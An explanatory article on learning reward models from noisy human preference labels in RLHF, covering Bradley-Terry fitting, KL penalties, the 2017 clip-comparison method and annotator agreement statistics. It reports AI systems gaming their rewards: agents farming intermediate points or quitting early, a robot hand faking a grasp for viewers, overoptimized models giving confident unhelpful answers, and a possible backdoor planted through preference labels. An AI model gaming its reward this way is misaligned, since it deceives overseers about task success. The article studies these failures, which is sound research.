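# Learning rewards from human preferences when the feedback is unreliable

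## What it means to learn a reward from human judgments

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's opinions of its behavior. People compare two things the system has done and say which is better, many thousands of times. A second model learns to predict their choices and expresses its prediction as a score. Training then adjusts the system so that its behavior scores higher. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to two research groups that proposed it independently in 2011. Experiments in 2017 gave it its modern form, and it became famous in late 2022 as one of the methods used to train ChatGPT.

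The people who supply the comparisons get some of them wrong because they hurry, share prejudices, and often see only part of what they are judging. How much these mistakes harm the trained system depends on what kind they are, and the learning algorithm receives only the answers.

### Reward and policy

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn a higher numerical score. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains it with a thermostat that starts with no rule for heating a room. At each step it reads the temperature, say 65°F, and switches the heater on or off. It gets one point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and nothing otherwise. At first it switches at random and the temperature swings. Over many rounds, training increases the frequency of choices that earned points, until the heater mostly runs when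 the room is cold and stops when it is warm.

The points are the reward, and the rule that links each temperature to an action is the policy. In a language model, the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible reply to a prompt. The prompt corresponds to the room temperature, and the reply corresponds to the switch.

The method is appealing because nobody has to work out when the heater should run. But the policy is good only by the standard of the reward somebody wrote. If the sensor is next to the radiator, a policy can get the maximum reward by keeping that corner at 70 degrees while the rest of the room stays cold.

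### Goals that are easier to recognize than to write down

A thermostat's reward can be written in one line, but Kaufmann and colleagues ask how one would write a reward for a household robot or a car in city traffic. When designers try, the agent often collects the reward without completing the task, which is called reward hacking. In the survey's examples, some agents kept gathering intermediate points and never reached the goal, while others quit a game early to avoid losing points. Adding more intermediate rewards speeds up learning but also tends to add loopholes.

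An alternative to writing the reward as a formula is to infer it from people's demonstrations of the task. This requires someone who can do the task well, and the trained system rarely performs much better than that person. People also often act differently from how they would want a machine to act in their place.

Judging a reply is much easier than writing a good one or specifying what makes it good. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to several language models. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma." Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source because the answer could change. The person preferred the second reply. Such a choice takes seconds, and it favors a useful caveat that few people would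 have thought to put in a specification. Liu and colleagues add that for tone or politeness, there is often no single correct reply to imitate. Lambert treats this gap between recognizing a good answer and producing one as a core reason why preference data works at all.

### The feedback channel

An annotator is a person who makes these comparisons, and a preference label records the result of one comparison, either the option the annotator chose or a tie. The feedback channel is the series of links from what people want to what the annotator sees, then to the annotator's judgment, and then to the recorded label that reaches the learner. Two more links connect the labels to behavior: a reward model fitted to the labels and a policy trained against that model. Each link can fail in its own ways. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper,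 Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest catalog of these failures.

The true reward is the score that would reflect what people want. Nobody can observe it, so researchers who want to measure errors run experiments with a known score and hide it from the learner. Outside such experiments, the first problem is who gives the judgments. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI reported that about half of its annotators were Filipino or Bangladeshi and about half were aged 25 to 34, and that it selected annotators partly for agreement with its own researchers. These annotators may not want the same things as the eventual users.

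Human judgments of behavior depend on what the annotators can see. In one project, annotators trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, but they watched it as a flat image. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked the same to the annotators as reaching for it.

Many annotators earn a fixed sum per comparison, so they have a reason to hurry. Even careful annotators can mistake a confident tone for accuracy.

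Some interfaces let annotators mark how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of five or eight steps, but developers commonly reduce this to a choice between answers before training. Casper and colleagues give an example of how this can make a learner prefer the worse action. Suppose annotators always value action A at 1. They value action B at 10 when they notice its merit, which happens 40% of the time, and at 0 otherwise. B's average rating is 4, but annotators choose A in 60% of comparisons, so a learner trained only on their choices will rank A higher.

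To build a reward model, engineers usually take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it to give higher scores to the replies people preferred. They usually fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that relates the probability of a choice to the difference between two scores. Only the differences matter, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. The formula assumes that people choose in a particular way, and when that assumption is wrong, the model of the annotators is said to be misspecified. Even with correct labels, the reward model can learn to reward the wrong trait, because many different scoring functions fit the same data. If good answers in the data also happened to sound confident, a model that scores confidence fits about as well as one that scores quality.

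Training the policy makes high-scoring behavior more likely, which changes what annotators see next. If the reward model overrates a feature, replies with that feature become more common in the next batch of comparisons. Replies with an underrated feature disappear from the batch, so annotators lose the chance to correct the score.

Developers therefore limit how far training can move the policy. The usual measure of the distance is KL divergence, which compares the probabilities P that the new policy gives to each reply y with the probabilities Q that the starting policy gave:

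KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) )

It is zero when the two agree everywhere. Take a prompt with only two possible replies. If the starting policy gave each 50%, raising one of them to 90% costs 0.37. If the starting policy gave that reply only 1%, raising it to 90% costs 3.82, about ten times as much. The penalty thus falls most heavily on replies that the original model would almost never have produced. Training then maximizes

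average predicted reward − (1/η) · KL(new policy‖starting policy)

where η is the optimization strength: the larger it is, the cheaper it becomes to move away from the start. Liu and colleagues give the exact solution. Each reply's new probability is its old probability multiplied by e raised to the power η times its score, with everything rescaled to add up to one. The formula shows directly what an error in the score does. If the reward model overrates a reply by one point, the odds of that reply against a correctly scored rival grow by an extra factor of 2.7 when η is 1, and of about 148 when η is 5.

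### Four things that go by the name of noise

Suppose 100 annotators compare the same two answers, and seventy choose A while thirty choose B. The thirty votes for B could arise from at least four situations that call for different responses, though engineers often describe them all as noise.

The thirty may have made random errors, which are mistakes that are independent from one label to the next, as when an annotator means to choose A and clicks the button for B. With more labels, such mistakes average out and the majority choice is correct.

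The majority of annotators may be wrong. Systematic bias means errors in the same direction across annotators or items, as when most annotators pick the longer of two answers although it contains nothing that the shorter one lacks. Collecting more labels would then only make the learner more confident in the wrong answer. Besides length, Lambert lists formatting, flattery of the user's opinions, and a tendency to choose an answer based on its opening words. Length and formatting are easier to detect and reduce in training. Flattery is harder because people who buy labels seldom think to warn annotators against it.

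Annotators can disagree without any of them being wrong, because people want different things. One annotator might give brisk advice to someone panicking about tomorrow's presentation, while another would give sympathy. Collecting more labels measures this split more precisely but doesn't settle which side the system should take. Casper and colleagues object that standard methods treat such differences as noise around a single shared preference, so the majority's preferences override those of smaller groups. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), a study of how people's preferences differ, begins its criticisms of RLHF with the question of whose feedback it is. Liu and colleagues describe the same difficulty in statistical terms, arguing that someone has to decide whether the reward should be the average person's, a group's or an individual's before anyone can estimate it.

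Some of the labels may not be human judgments of the two answers at all. This is corruption of the channel, as when a worker pastes both answers into a chatbot and submits its choice. Corruption can also be deliberate. An annotator could plant a hidden trigger in the trained system by preferring harmful behavior whenever a certain phrase appears. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether this attack is feasible, but they note that a similar one on a different kind of training data needed very few examples. Averaging is a poor defense because an attacker can target a part of the data that has few honest labels. The remedy is to find and remove the source of the corrupted labels.

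The four cases can overlap. Carelessness is the standard example of a source of random error, but a tired annotator who stops reading and judges answers by length is biased. Instructions can also introduce bias, since annotators told to favor text that meets certain constraints may come to prefer evasive answers with little content. In all four cases the learner receives the same count of seventy to thirty. To tell them apart, it needs more information, such as repeated questions to the same person, a few items with known answers, or a record of who gave each label.

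### From unreliable labels to unreliable behavior

A wrong label does more damage in RLHF than in most uses of machine learning, where it leads, at worst, to some wrong predictions. The damage in RLHF happens in three steps.

The fitted reward, which estimates what annotators would approve, becomes the system's objective. Training then optimizes the policy for this estimate, even where approval differs from what people want or what benefits them.

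Optimization then moves the policy toward the replies that score highest, which may be good or may just be overrated by the reward model. Stronger optimization increases the share that are overrated. Overoptimization is the stage at which raising the reward model's score lowers the true reward. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones. An overoptimized policy earns higher scores on new prompts as well as old ones, but the scores no longer reflect what people wanted. Typical results are long, confident, unhelpful answers. Lambert considers the problem unavoidable in RLHF because the reward is a learned approximation, though limits on KL divergence can reduce it.

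Finally, the people who label the training data, or people like them, often judge whether training succeeded. The true reward is unavailable, so developers usually test a reward model by training a policy on it and asking humans to rate the results. Casper and colleagues observe that training and testing then both rely on human approval, so their failures will be correlated. Annotators who mistake confidence for accuracy when they label the data will probably make the same mistake when they grade the finished system, and the system will appear to have improved.

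### Human labels in current training

In early 2023, "post-training", the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, mostly meant RLHF. In the November 2026 version of the textbook, Lambert describes RLHF as one of three parts of post-training. The other two are imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on checkable rewards, where a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or code passes its tests. DeepSeek R1, an influential reasoning model of 2025, combined these parts. Its training included a long stage on checkable reasoning problems and a last round that mixed checkable rewards with reward models fitted to preferences.

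Preference labels can also come from other AI models, which are cheaper than human labelers. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and an AI comparison costs less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human labels as high in noise and low in bias, and AI labels as low in noise and high in bias. "Low in bias" must mean low compared with AI labels, since the same book lists several human biases.

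Developers do not publish how much human data goes into their latest models. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* reports that most providers still depend heavily on RLHF and disclose little about how they do it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, a 2026 model, lists material from users and human trainers among the training data. Anthropic says it post-trained Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, toward the values in a written constitution. Anthropic also uses paid workers, who help improve its models through "preference selection," according to a passage from its Claude Opus 4.8 system card reproduced by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas.

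Human judgments are still needed alongside checkable rewards, because many tasks have no answer to check. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) gives judging and proposing research ideas as examples, and trains on preferences inferred from a community's existing behavior. Another approach is to write a rubric, which is a list of criteria for quality, and have a language model grade the output on each criterion. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that training then depends strongly on the quality of the grader. Even in mathematics, where a program can confirm the result, someone has to decide whether to reward style, consistency or brevity as well, and by how much.

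## The 2017 method: from pairs of video clips to a trained agent

Researchers had trained agents on human judgments for years before 2017, but only on small problems. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) had a trainer watch an agent and signal approval or disapproval. Their program, TAMER, fitted a model to these signals and took whichever action it predicted the trainer would approve of most. Knox and Stone reported in *TAMER* that the program cleared more than 50 lines of Tetris on average by its third game. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) asked for rankings instead. An expert watched a complete demonstration and said whether it beat the best one so far, and about two dozen answers were enough to produce a competent policy on two standard test problems. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*,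 Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) used short snippets, which are easier to judge than complete demonstrations, but the expert in their experiments was a computer program.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind, kept the short clips and rebuilt the rest of the method around deep neural networks. Akrour's group had scored behavior as a weighted sum of a fixed list of features, in tasks with at most four degrees of freedom. The 2017 agents controlled simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and played Atari games from the screen image. Training them took about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier experiments but less than ten times as much human time, because each clip was short.

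### Three processes at once

Training starts with an agent that acts at random and a first batch of comparisons between its random behaviors. Three processes then run side by side:

1. The policy acts in the game or simulator, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more predicted reward.
2. A program picks pairs of short clips from the policy's behavior and sends them to an annotator.
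3. Another program refits the reward model to the annotators' answers.

The processes run asynchronously, so the reward changes while the policy is learning to maximize it. This arrangement also makes human feedback practical. These agents can need thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could watch, so the reward model scores all of it and people compare clips that cover less than 1%.

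The annotator sees two clips of one to two seconds each and can answer that the left or right one is better, that they tie, or that it is impossible to tell. The program records 1 for the chosen clip and 0 for the other, or one half for each if they tie. If the annotator can't tell, it discards the pair. Answers took three to five seconds on average. With shorter clips, people needed a while just to understand the situation, and with longer ones, the answer time grew in step with clip length. Christiano and colleagues chose about the shortest length at which this growth began.

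The contractors who did most of this work had fairly tight instructions. They were told to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only what they saw. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, they were told to look first at whether its center moved to the right and to use its height as a tiebreaker. Contractors for the Atari games played each game for five minutes before they began. Because the contractors were applying a stated rule, there was much less room for differences of taste than if they had been asked which of two essays was better.

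### From a comparison to a reward

The link between a choice and a reward is the Bradley-Terry model. Add up the predicted reward over every step of a clip, and call the total R. The predicted probability that the annotator prefers clip A to clip B is then

P(A over B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

If the totals are equal, the probability is 50%, and it approaches 100% as A's lead grows. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

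A more general version multiplies the difference R(A) − R(B) by a rationality parameter, β, which measures how sharply an annotator's choices follow differences in reward. At β = 0 the annotator guesses, and as β grows the annotator approaches perfect accuracy. The 2017 formula sets β to 1. For any one annotator, this doesn't limit the predictions the formula can make, because doubling every reward changes them exactly as doubling β would. The scale of the learned rewards is therefore arbitrary, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled them to a fixed spread before using them to train the policy.

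Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters to make the recorded answers as probable as possible. The quantity to minimize is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −Σ [ μ(A) · log P(A over B) + μ(B) · log P(B over A) ]

The sum runs over all comparisons, and μ(A) and μ(B) are the recorded labels: 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or one half each.

Suppose the current reward model gives clip A 0.08 per step and clip B 0.02 per step. Each clip has 25 steps, so the totals are 2.0 and 0.5. The difference of 1.5 gives a predicted probability of 82% that the annotator chooses A. The loss is −log 0.82, or 0.20, if the annotator chooses A, and −log 0.18, or 1.70, if the annotator chooses B. Training responds to the slope of the loss, which is 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second. Choosing A therefore widens the gap between the clips a little, while choosing B narrows it more than four times as strongly.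 This larger adjustment helps the model learn when its prediction is wrong, but it also gives an accidental choice of B more influence than a correct choice of A.

The label applies to the clip as a whole and doesn't identify which of the 25 steps made it better. Only other comparisons, in which some of the same events appear alongside different ones, can show that. The formula and the loss are still in use. For example, *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses both to learn separate rewards from several teachers with conflicting priorities.

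### Allowing for wrong answers

The Bradley-Terry model already expects mistakes, but only between clips of similar quality. When the totals differ by 8, it gives the worse clip about one chance in 3,000. A contractor who presses the wrong arrow key does so far more often than that, however obvious the right answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers uniformly at random. A random answer favors A half the time, so the probability becomes

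P′ = 0.9 · P + 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.9P + 0.05

which is the form that Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, wrote into their own version of the method. However large the difference in reward, the model now leaves a 5% chance of a wrong answer. The same formula results from a flip rate ε of 5%, the probability that a label comes out as the opposite of what it should be, since (1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P) is also 0.9P + 0.05 when ε is 0.05.

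The 5% floor can greatly reduce the effect of a mistaken label. Suppose again that the totals differ by 8 and the annotator picks the worse clip. Under the plain formula, the loss is 8.0 and its slope is almost 1, so training pushes hard to shrink a gap that was correct. With the floor, the loss is 3.0 and the slope falls to 0.006, which leaves the gap almost unchanged. In the milder example, with a difference of 1.5, the slope for a contradicting label drops from 0.82 to 0.63. The floor also weakens correct labels that contradict the reward model, so if the model is badly wrong about a pair, a correct label has as little effect as a mistaken one does when the model is right.

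The ten percent figure was an assumption, applied equally to every annotator and every pair. Assuming too much error can also cause problems. *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) simulated users of varying competence who compared an agent's routes through a small grid. When the learner underestimated the user's competence, the user made more mistakes. A learner that assumed a more reliable user improved faster and soon presented behaviors that were easier to tell apart, while one that assumed too little competence kept presenting poor and similar ones.

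Two further precautions keep the reward model from memorizing individual labels, including wrong ones. Christiano and colleagues held out about 37% of the labels and adjusted the constraints on the network to keep its loss on those labels 10% to 50% above its loss on the training labels. They also trained an ensemble, usually of three reward models, each on its own random resample of the data, and averaged their normalized predictions.

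The program also used the ensemble to choose its questions. It drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, had each reward model predict the answer, and sent the annotator the pairs on which the predictions varied most. Active selection of this kind could be much more efficient than random selection in the small problems of Wilson and colleagues, but it made performance worse on some tasks in the 2017 experiments. Christiano and colleagues call the rule a crude approximation and would have preferred to rank questions by the expected value of the information. The two rankings can differ because the models' predictions may vary on a pair whose answer would not change what the agent should do.

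Later studies also found little benefit from choosing clips by uncertainty. Ibarz and colleagues found that ensemble disagreement was no better than random selection and slower to run, and they dropped the ensemble. Adikari and colleagues also sample at random and report only a modest gain from an uncertainty-based selection rule. Researchers have since used ensembles to make policies cautious where the predicted reward is uncertain.

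### Seven hundred labels for a robot, 5,500 for a game

To measure how well this worked, Christiano and colleagues used tasks with a known reward and hid it. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen. They also removed the signals that end an episode when a robot falls over or a player dies, because these signals reveal something about the goal. Each task had three versions, in which the agent learned from people, from synthetic labels that always favored the clip with the higher true reward, or directly from the true reward.

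On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 labels did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, although their results varied more from run to run. With 1,400 synthetic labels, agents did slightly better than with the true reward. This may be because the learned reward also credits behavior that usually leads up to success, which gives the agent earlier guidance. Depending on the task, human labels ranged from half as efficient as error-free synthetic labels to equally efficient.

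Ant, a four-legged robot, was an exception where human labels clearly beat synthetic ones. Contractors had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, and this hint proved useful. The built-in reward contained a similar bonus, but it helped less. Some of the advantage of human labels therefore came from the instructions.

The seven Atari games were harder. With 3,300 synthetic labels, the agent matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. On Seaquest and Qbert it got near that level more slowly, and on Space Invaders and Breakout it improved a lot but never reached it. People gave 5,500 labels per game. On most games, their labels worked as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 synthetic labels. Christiano and colleagues offer three possible reasons why human labels sometimes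 did worse: mistakes, inconsistency between contractors working on the same run, and the contractors' irregular hours, which could concentrate the labels in a narrow part of the game.

With human labels, the agent never got past the first level of Qbert, a game about hopping around a pyramid to change the color of its blocks. The proposed explanation is that short clips of Qbert are confusing and hard to evaluate. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's account of the project, lists Qbert and Breakout as games where the method "failed to work at all."

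In Enduro, by contrast, the agent trained on human preferences outscored one trained with the same type of algorithm on the true reward. The player in this driving game earns points by overtaking other cars, and an agent that steers at random hardly ever overtakes any, so the true reward gives it little to learn from. Human annotators tended to favor any progress toward passing a car.

These comparisons between human and synthetic labels are based on little evidence. The synthetic results average three or five runs per task, but each human result comes from a single run, and on two of the robot tasks one of the researchers supplied the labels. A figure such as "40% fewer" is therefore a rough estimate.

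The method's main purpose was to teach behavior for which no reward existed. The researchers taught the Hopper robot to do backflips and land upright each time, using 900 comparisons in under an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the policy meanwhile went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. A backflip reward that took two hours to write by hand also worked, but the same account says it produced a much less elegant flip. Another 800 comparisons taught a two-legged robot to run on one leg, and 1,300 taught an Enduro agent to stay level with other cars. At these quantities, human labor no longer cost far more than computing. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 Atari labels cost about $36 in labor at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

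### How much the mistakes mattered

The 2017 experiments could not separate the possible reasons why human labels lagged behind synthetic ones. A year later, Ibarz and colleagues tried to separate them on nine Atari games. They first trained the agent to imitate an expert player, then used up to 6,800 comparisons to improve it. They estimated that their contractors mislabeled between 5% and 10% of pairs, and then corrupted synthetic labels at known rates to see how such mistakes affect the agent.

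In most games, errors at this rate did little harm, but they badly hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. Points are rare in that game, so most pairs of clips contain none and end in a tie, and few labels help show what earns points. This probably makes each wrong label more harmful, and it shows why no single error rate is tolerable for every task.

Besides making random mistakes, the annotators had preferences that misled the agent. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, which the game's score does not penalize, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain by letting the ball past and then getting an easy hit after the restart. To encourage the agent, annotators also favored clips in which it seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, but this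 created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits," in which the agent repeated the same fruitless movements.

These annotators rewarded apparent progress toward the goal, which had worked in Enduro. Whether that helps depends on whether the agent can keep earning reward for progress without reaching the goal. In the 2018 experiments, human labels beat synthetic ones only in Beamrider. Extra human labels could still help where the annotators' priorities differed from the game's scoring, as in Pong, where the agent played significantly better with more human labels.

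### Why the labels have to keep coming

Christiano and colleagues also tested the parts of their method by removing or replacing them one at a time. On the robot tasks, predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting numerical scores, probably because the size of the rewards varies so much. On Atari, where the scores had been reduced to little more than their sign, neither was consistently better. Replacing clips with single frames made each label much less informative.

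In the most instructive test, all the labels were gathered at the beginning of training. In Pong, agents trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same rally endlessly. The labels were synthetic and contained no errors, so this failure can occur without annotator mistakes. The early clips show an agent that plays almost at random. A reward model fitted to them captures only part of the true reward, and as the policy improves, the agent reaches situations that no annotator has judged. Leike and colleagues add that the reward model may overestimate the reward in those situations, in which case the agent learns to seek them out.

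With continued labeling, annotators would have seen the long rallies and compared them with winning shots. The standard procedure therefore spread the comparisons over the course of training. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons used clips from the untrained policy, and annotators made the rest at a gradually falling rate. For Atari, the reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 labels, so that old labels would not outweigh those about new behavior.

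A different experiment by Ibarz and colleagues strengthens the case. They took the reward model from the best run on each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. This reward model had already been trained on a full set of labels, including labels on skilled play, so it should have made the task easier. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original procedure in any game. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward kept rising while the game score collapsed.

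Timing is part of the explanation. The learned reward usually tracked the true one well over 1,000 steps, but less closely over 25. If the reward model gives credit slightly before the event that earns points, an agent could go back and forth at that spot and never finish. If annotators are still labeling, their feedback corrects the error, but only once the behavior is common enough to appear in their clips. Even with continued labeling, Ibarz and colleagues saw the score drop for a while as predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy. The exploitation persisted only when the reward model was frozen.

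A good agent is therefore weak evidence of a good reward model. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found that rewards learned alongside one policy can fail to train a new one, and that the severity of the failure depends on the reward model's design and the mix of behavior in its data. They want researchers to test learned rewards by training new policies on them. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports such a test for a method that corrects a flawed reward function. New policies did nearly as well as possible in simulations of traffic control, blood glucose monitoring and a pandemic, but performance in the glucose task got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. A reward model seems to be reliable mainly for the range of behavior and the amount of optimization it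 has already been exposed to.

With continued feedback, annotators see new behavior as it appears, but they still have to recognize what is wrong with it. The contractors who penalized deaths in Montezuma's Revenge gave feedback throughout training, as did the people who watched the robot hand that only seemed to grasp.

### From clips to text

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Passages of text replaced the video clips. Labelers read a prompt and picked the best of four continuations, which spreads the effort of reading the prompt over more options. The formula extends to four options, so the probability of choosing one text is e raised to its reward, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all four. The reward model scores each text as a whole, so there are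 no rewards for individual steps to add up. The published loss does not include the 10% allowance for random answers.

The main addition was the penalty on KL divergence. An Atari agent starts out playing at random, so it has nothing worth preserving, but a language model already writes fluent text, and the penalty helps keep that text coherent.

The method needed very little data to change a model's writing style. After 5,000 comparisons aimed at cheerful or vividly descriptive writing, people preferred the new model to the original at least 86% of the time, and it made no difference whether the labels were collected at the start or throughout training. Summarizing Reddit posts took 60,000 labels, and the timing mattered. People preferred the model trained with continued labeling 71% of the time over one trained only on labels of the original model's summaries. The model without continued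 labeling often got facts wrong. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that style is easier to learn from a few examples.

The summarizing models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Labelers preferred the results to summaries written by people, but not to the first three sentences of the source text. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying. Ziegler and colleagues think some labelers checked for copied sentences as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate.

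## How consistent human annotators are, and what disagreement means

Ziegler and colleagues judged some of the same texts as their labelers to see how often the two groups agreed. When choosing among four texts, where guessing would give 25% agreement, researchers and labelers made the same choice 38% of the time for sentiment and 46% for summaries. The researchers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, so careless labeling can't explain all of the disagreement.

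### Attempts to raise agreement

OpenAI's next summarization project put much more effort into its labelers. As *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes, the labelers trained on a shared set of comparisons, received feedback, and could ask the researchers questions in a chat room. Only those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough kept the job. On one set of two-way comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Agreement between researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to 80% on the easiest. It reached about 95% when they had discussed the comparisons, but their judgments were then no longer independent.

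OpenAI used a similar process for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports 72.6% agreement among the labelers who produced the training data, all of whom had passed a screening test. A second group from the same vendors, hired without the test, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, so the screening did not visibly make labelers more consistent.

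Anthropic took a looser approach with the dataset it introduced in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Its researchers let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and chose which workers to keep mainly by reading their conversations. The researchers hoped that variety would make up for lighter checking. When they later compared their own labels with the crowdworkers', the two matched about 63% of the time.

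### What an agreement rate shows

Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so 63% on two options is closer to guessing than it sounds. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance. The table applies the formula to the rates above, assuming all options are equally likely.

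| Source | Who agreed with whom | Observed | By chance | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Researchers with each other | 60% | 25% | 0.47 |
| | Researchers with labelers, sentiment | 38% | 25% | 0.17 |
| | Researchers with labelers, summaries | 46% | 25% | 0.28 |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Researchers with each other | 73% | 50% | 0.46 |
| | Researchers with labelers | 77% | 50% | 0.54 |
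| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Screened labelers with each other | 72.6% | 50% | 0.45 |
| | Unscreened labelers with each other | 77.3% | 50% | 0.55 |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Researchers with crowdworkers | 63% | 50% | 0.26 |

After the correction, 60% on four options is about as good as 73% on two.

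Chance agreement can also be far above 50%. Two annotators checked the materials for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how assistants use what they know about a person. On one question they agreed 97.75% of the time, but both accepted nearly everything, so the agreement expected by chance was 97.77% and κ was −0.010. This result doesn't show that they would have noticed the same exceptions. On another question, where both answers were common, they agreed 99.25% of the time and κ was 0.985.

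The agreement rate also depends on how ties are treated. *MindTailor* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which people agreed 63% of the time when ties were counted as a third answer and 81% when ties were left out.

Filtering has a larger effect. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a κ of 0.890 for over 40,000 comparisons, using a version of the statistic that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Three to five people judged each comparison. The researchers kept the three judgments closest to each other and discarded the comparison if even those were more than two points apart on the scale. The previous dataset in the series, filtered the same way, scored 0.878. Both scores therefore mostly describe the comparisons that passed the filter. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, used individual ratings from the earlier project, including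 those the filter had removed, and got 0.389. They inferred preferences from separate ratings of each answer, so filtering may not explain the whole gap. For MultiPref, another dataset, they got 0.268.

An agreement rate, even a well-calculated one, is not enough to explain why people disagree. Suppose one answer in every pair is right and each annotator independently picks it 83% of the time. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.83² + 0.17² ≈ 72% of the time. Now suppose nobody makes mistakes, but 83% of people prefer one answer and 17% prefer the other. Two people picked at random again agree 72% of the time. In the summarization project, taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but agreement would rise in either case.

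Asking annotators the same questions again would separate random errors from differences in taste, because only random errors would make people contradict themselves. In a small test of this kind in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, then judged the same pairs three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. If every change were a random error, each choice would have had about a 20% chance of going against the person's usual preference, although some of the changes may only have been to "about the same." People repeated 74% of their strong preferences and 59% of their slight ones, but with so few comparisons that difference could be due to chance.

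### Reward models as judges of the labels

*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) checked the labels in Anthropic's dataset against eight reward models that had scored well on RewardBench, a public test. Each model scored both replies in every pair, and the researchers counted how many of the eight gave the higher score to the reply the crowdworker had chosen. None did for 7.1% of the labels, and one to three did for another 18.7%, so over 25% of the labels had low or no agreement with the models. That share was 39% for harmlessness labels and 21% for helpfulness labels.

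To find out why, three people relabeled 160 of the pairs and explained their answers. They could also answer that both replies were good or both were bad, which the original crowdworkers could not. Yeh and colleagues identified six sources of unreliability. The table gives each source's share among labels that contradicted all eight models, pairs in which both replies were bad, and pairs on which the relabelers disagreed.

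| Source of unreliability | Contradicts all eight models | Both replies bad | Relabelers disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear mislabeling | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| The question is a matter of taste | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| People apply different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| People set different thresholds for the same criterion | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Both replies contain harmful suggestions | 9% | 39% | 0% |
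| Both replies are false or irrelevant | 9% | 36% | 4% |

In one clear mislabeling, someone asked for date ideas other than board games, and the label favored a reply that suggested board games again. Most of the labels that all eight models rejected are mistakes of this kind. But the 64% figure covers only the labels that the relabelers also rejected, so the clear mistakes in that group make up less than 5% of the dataset. Where the relabelers disagreed with each other, very few of the problems came from clear mistakes.

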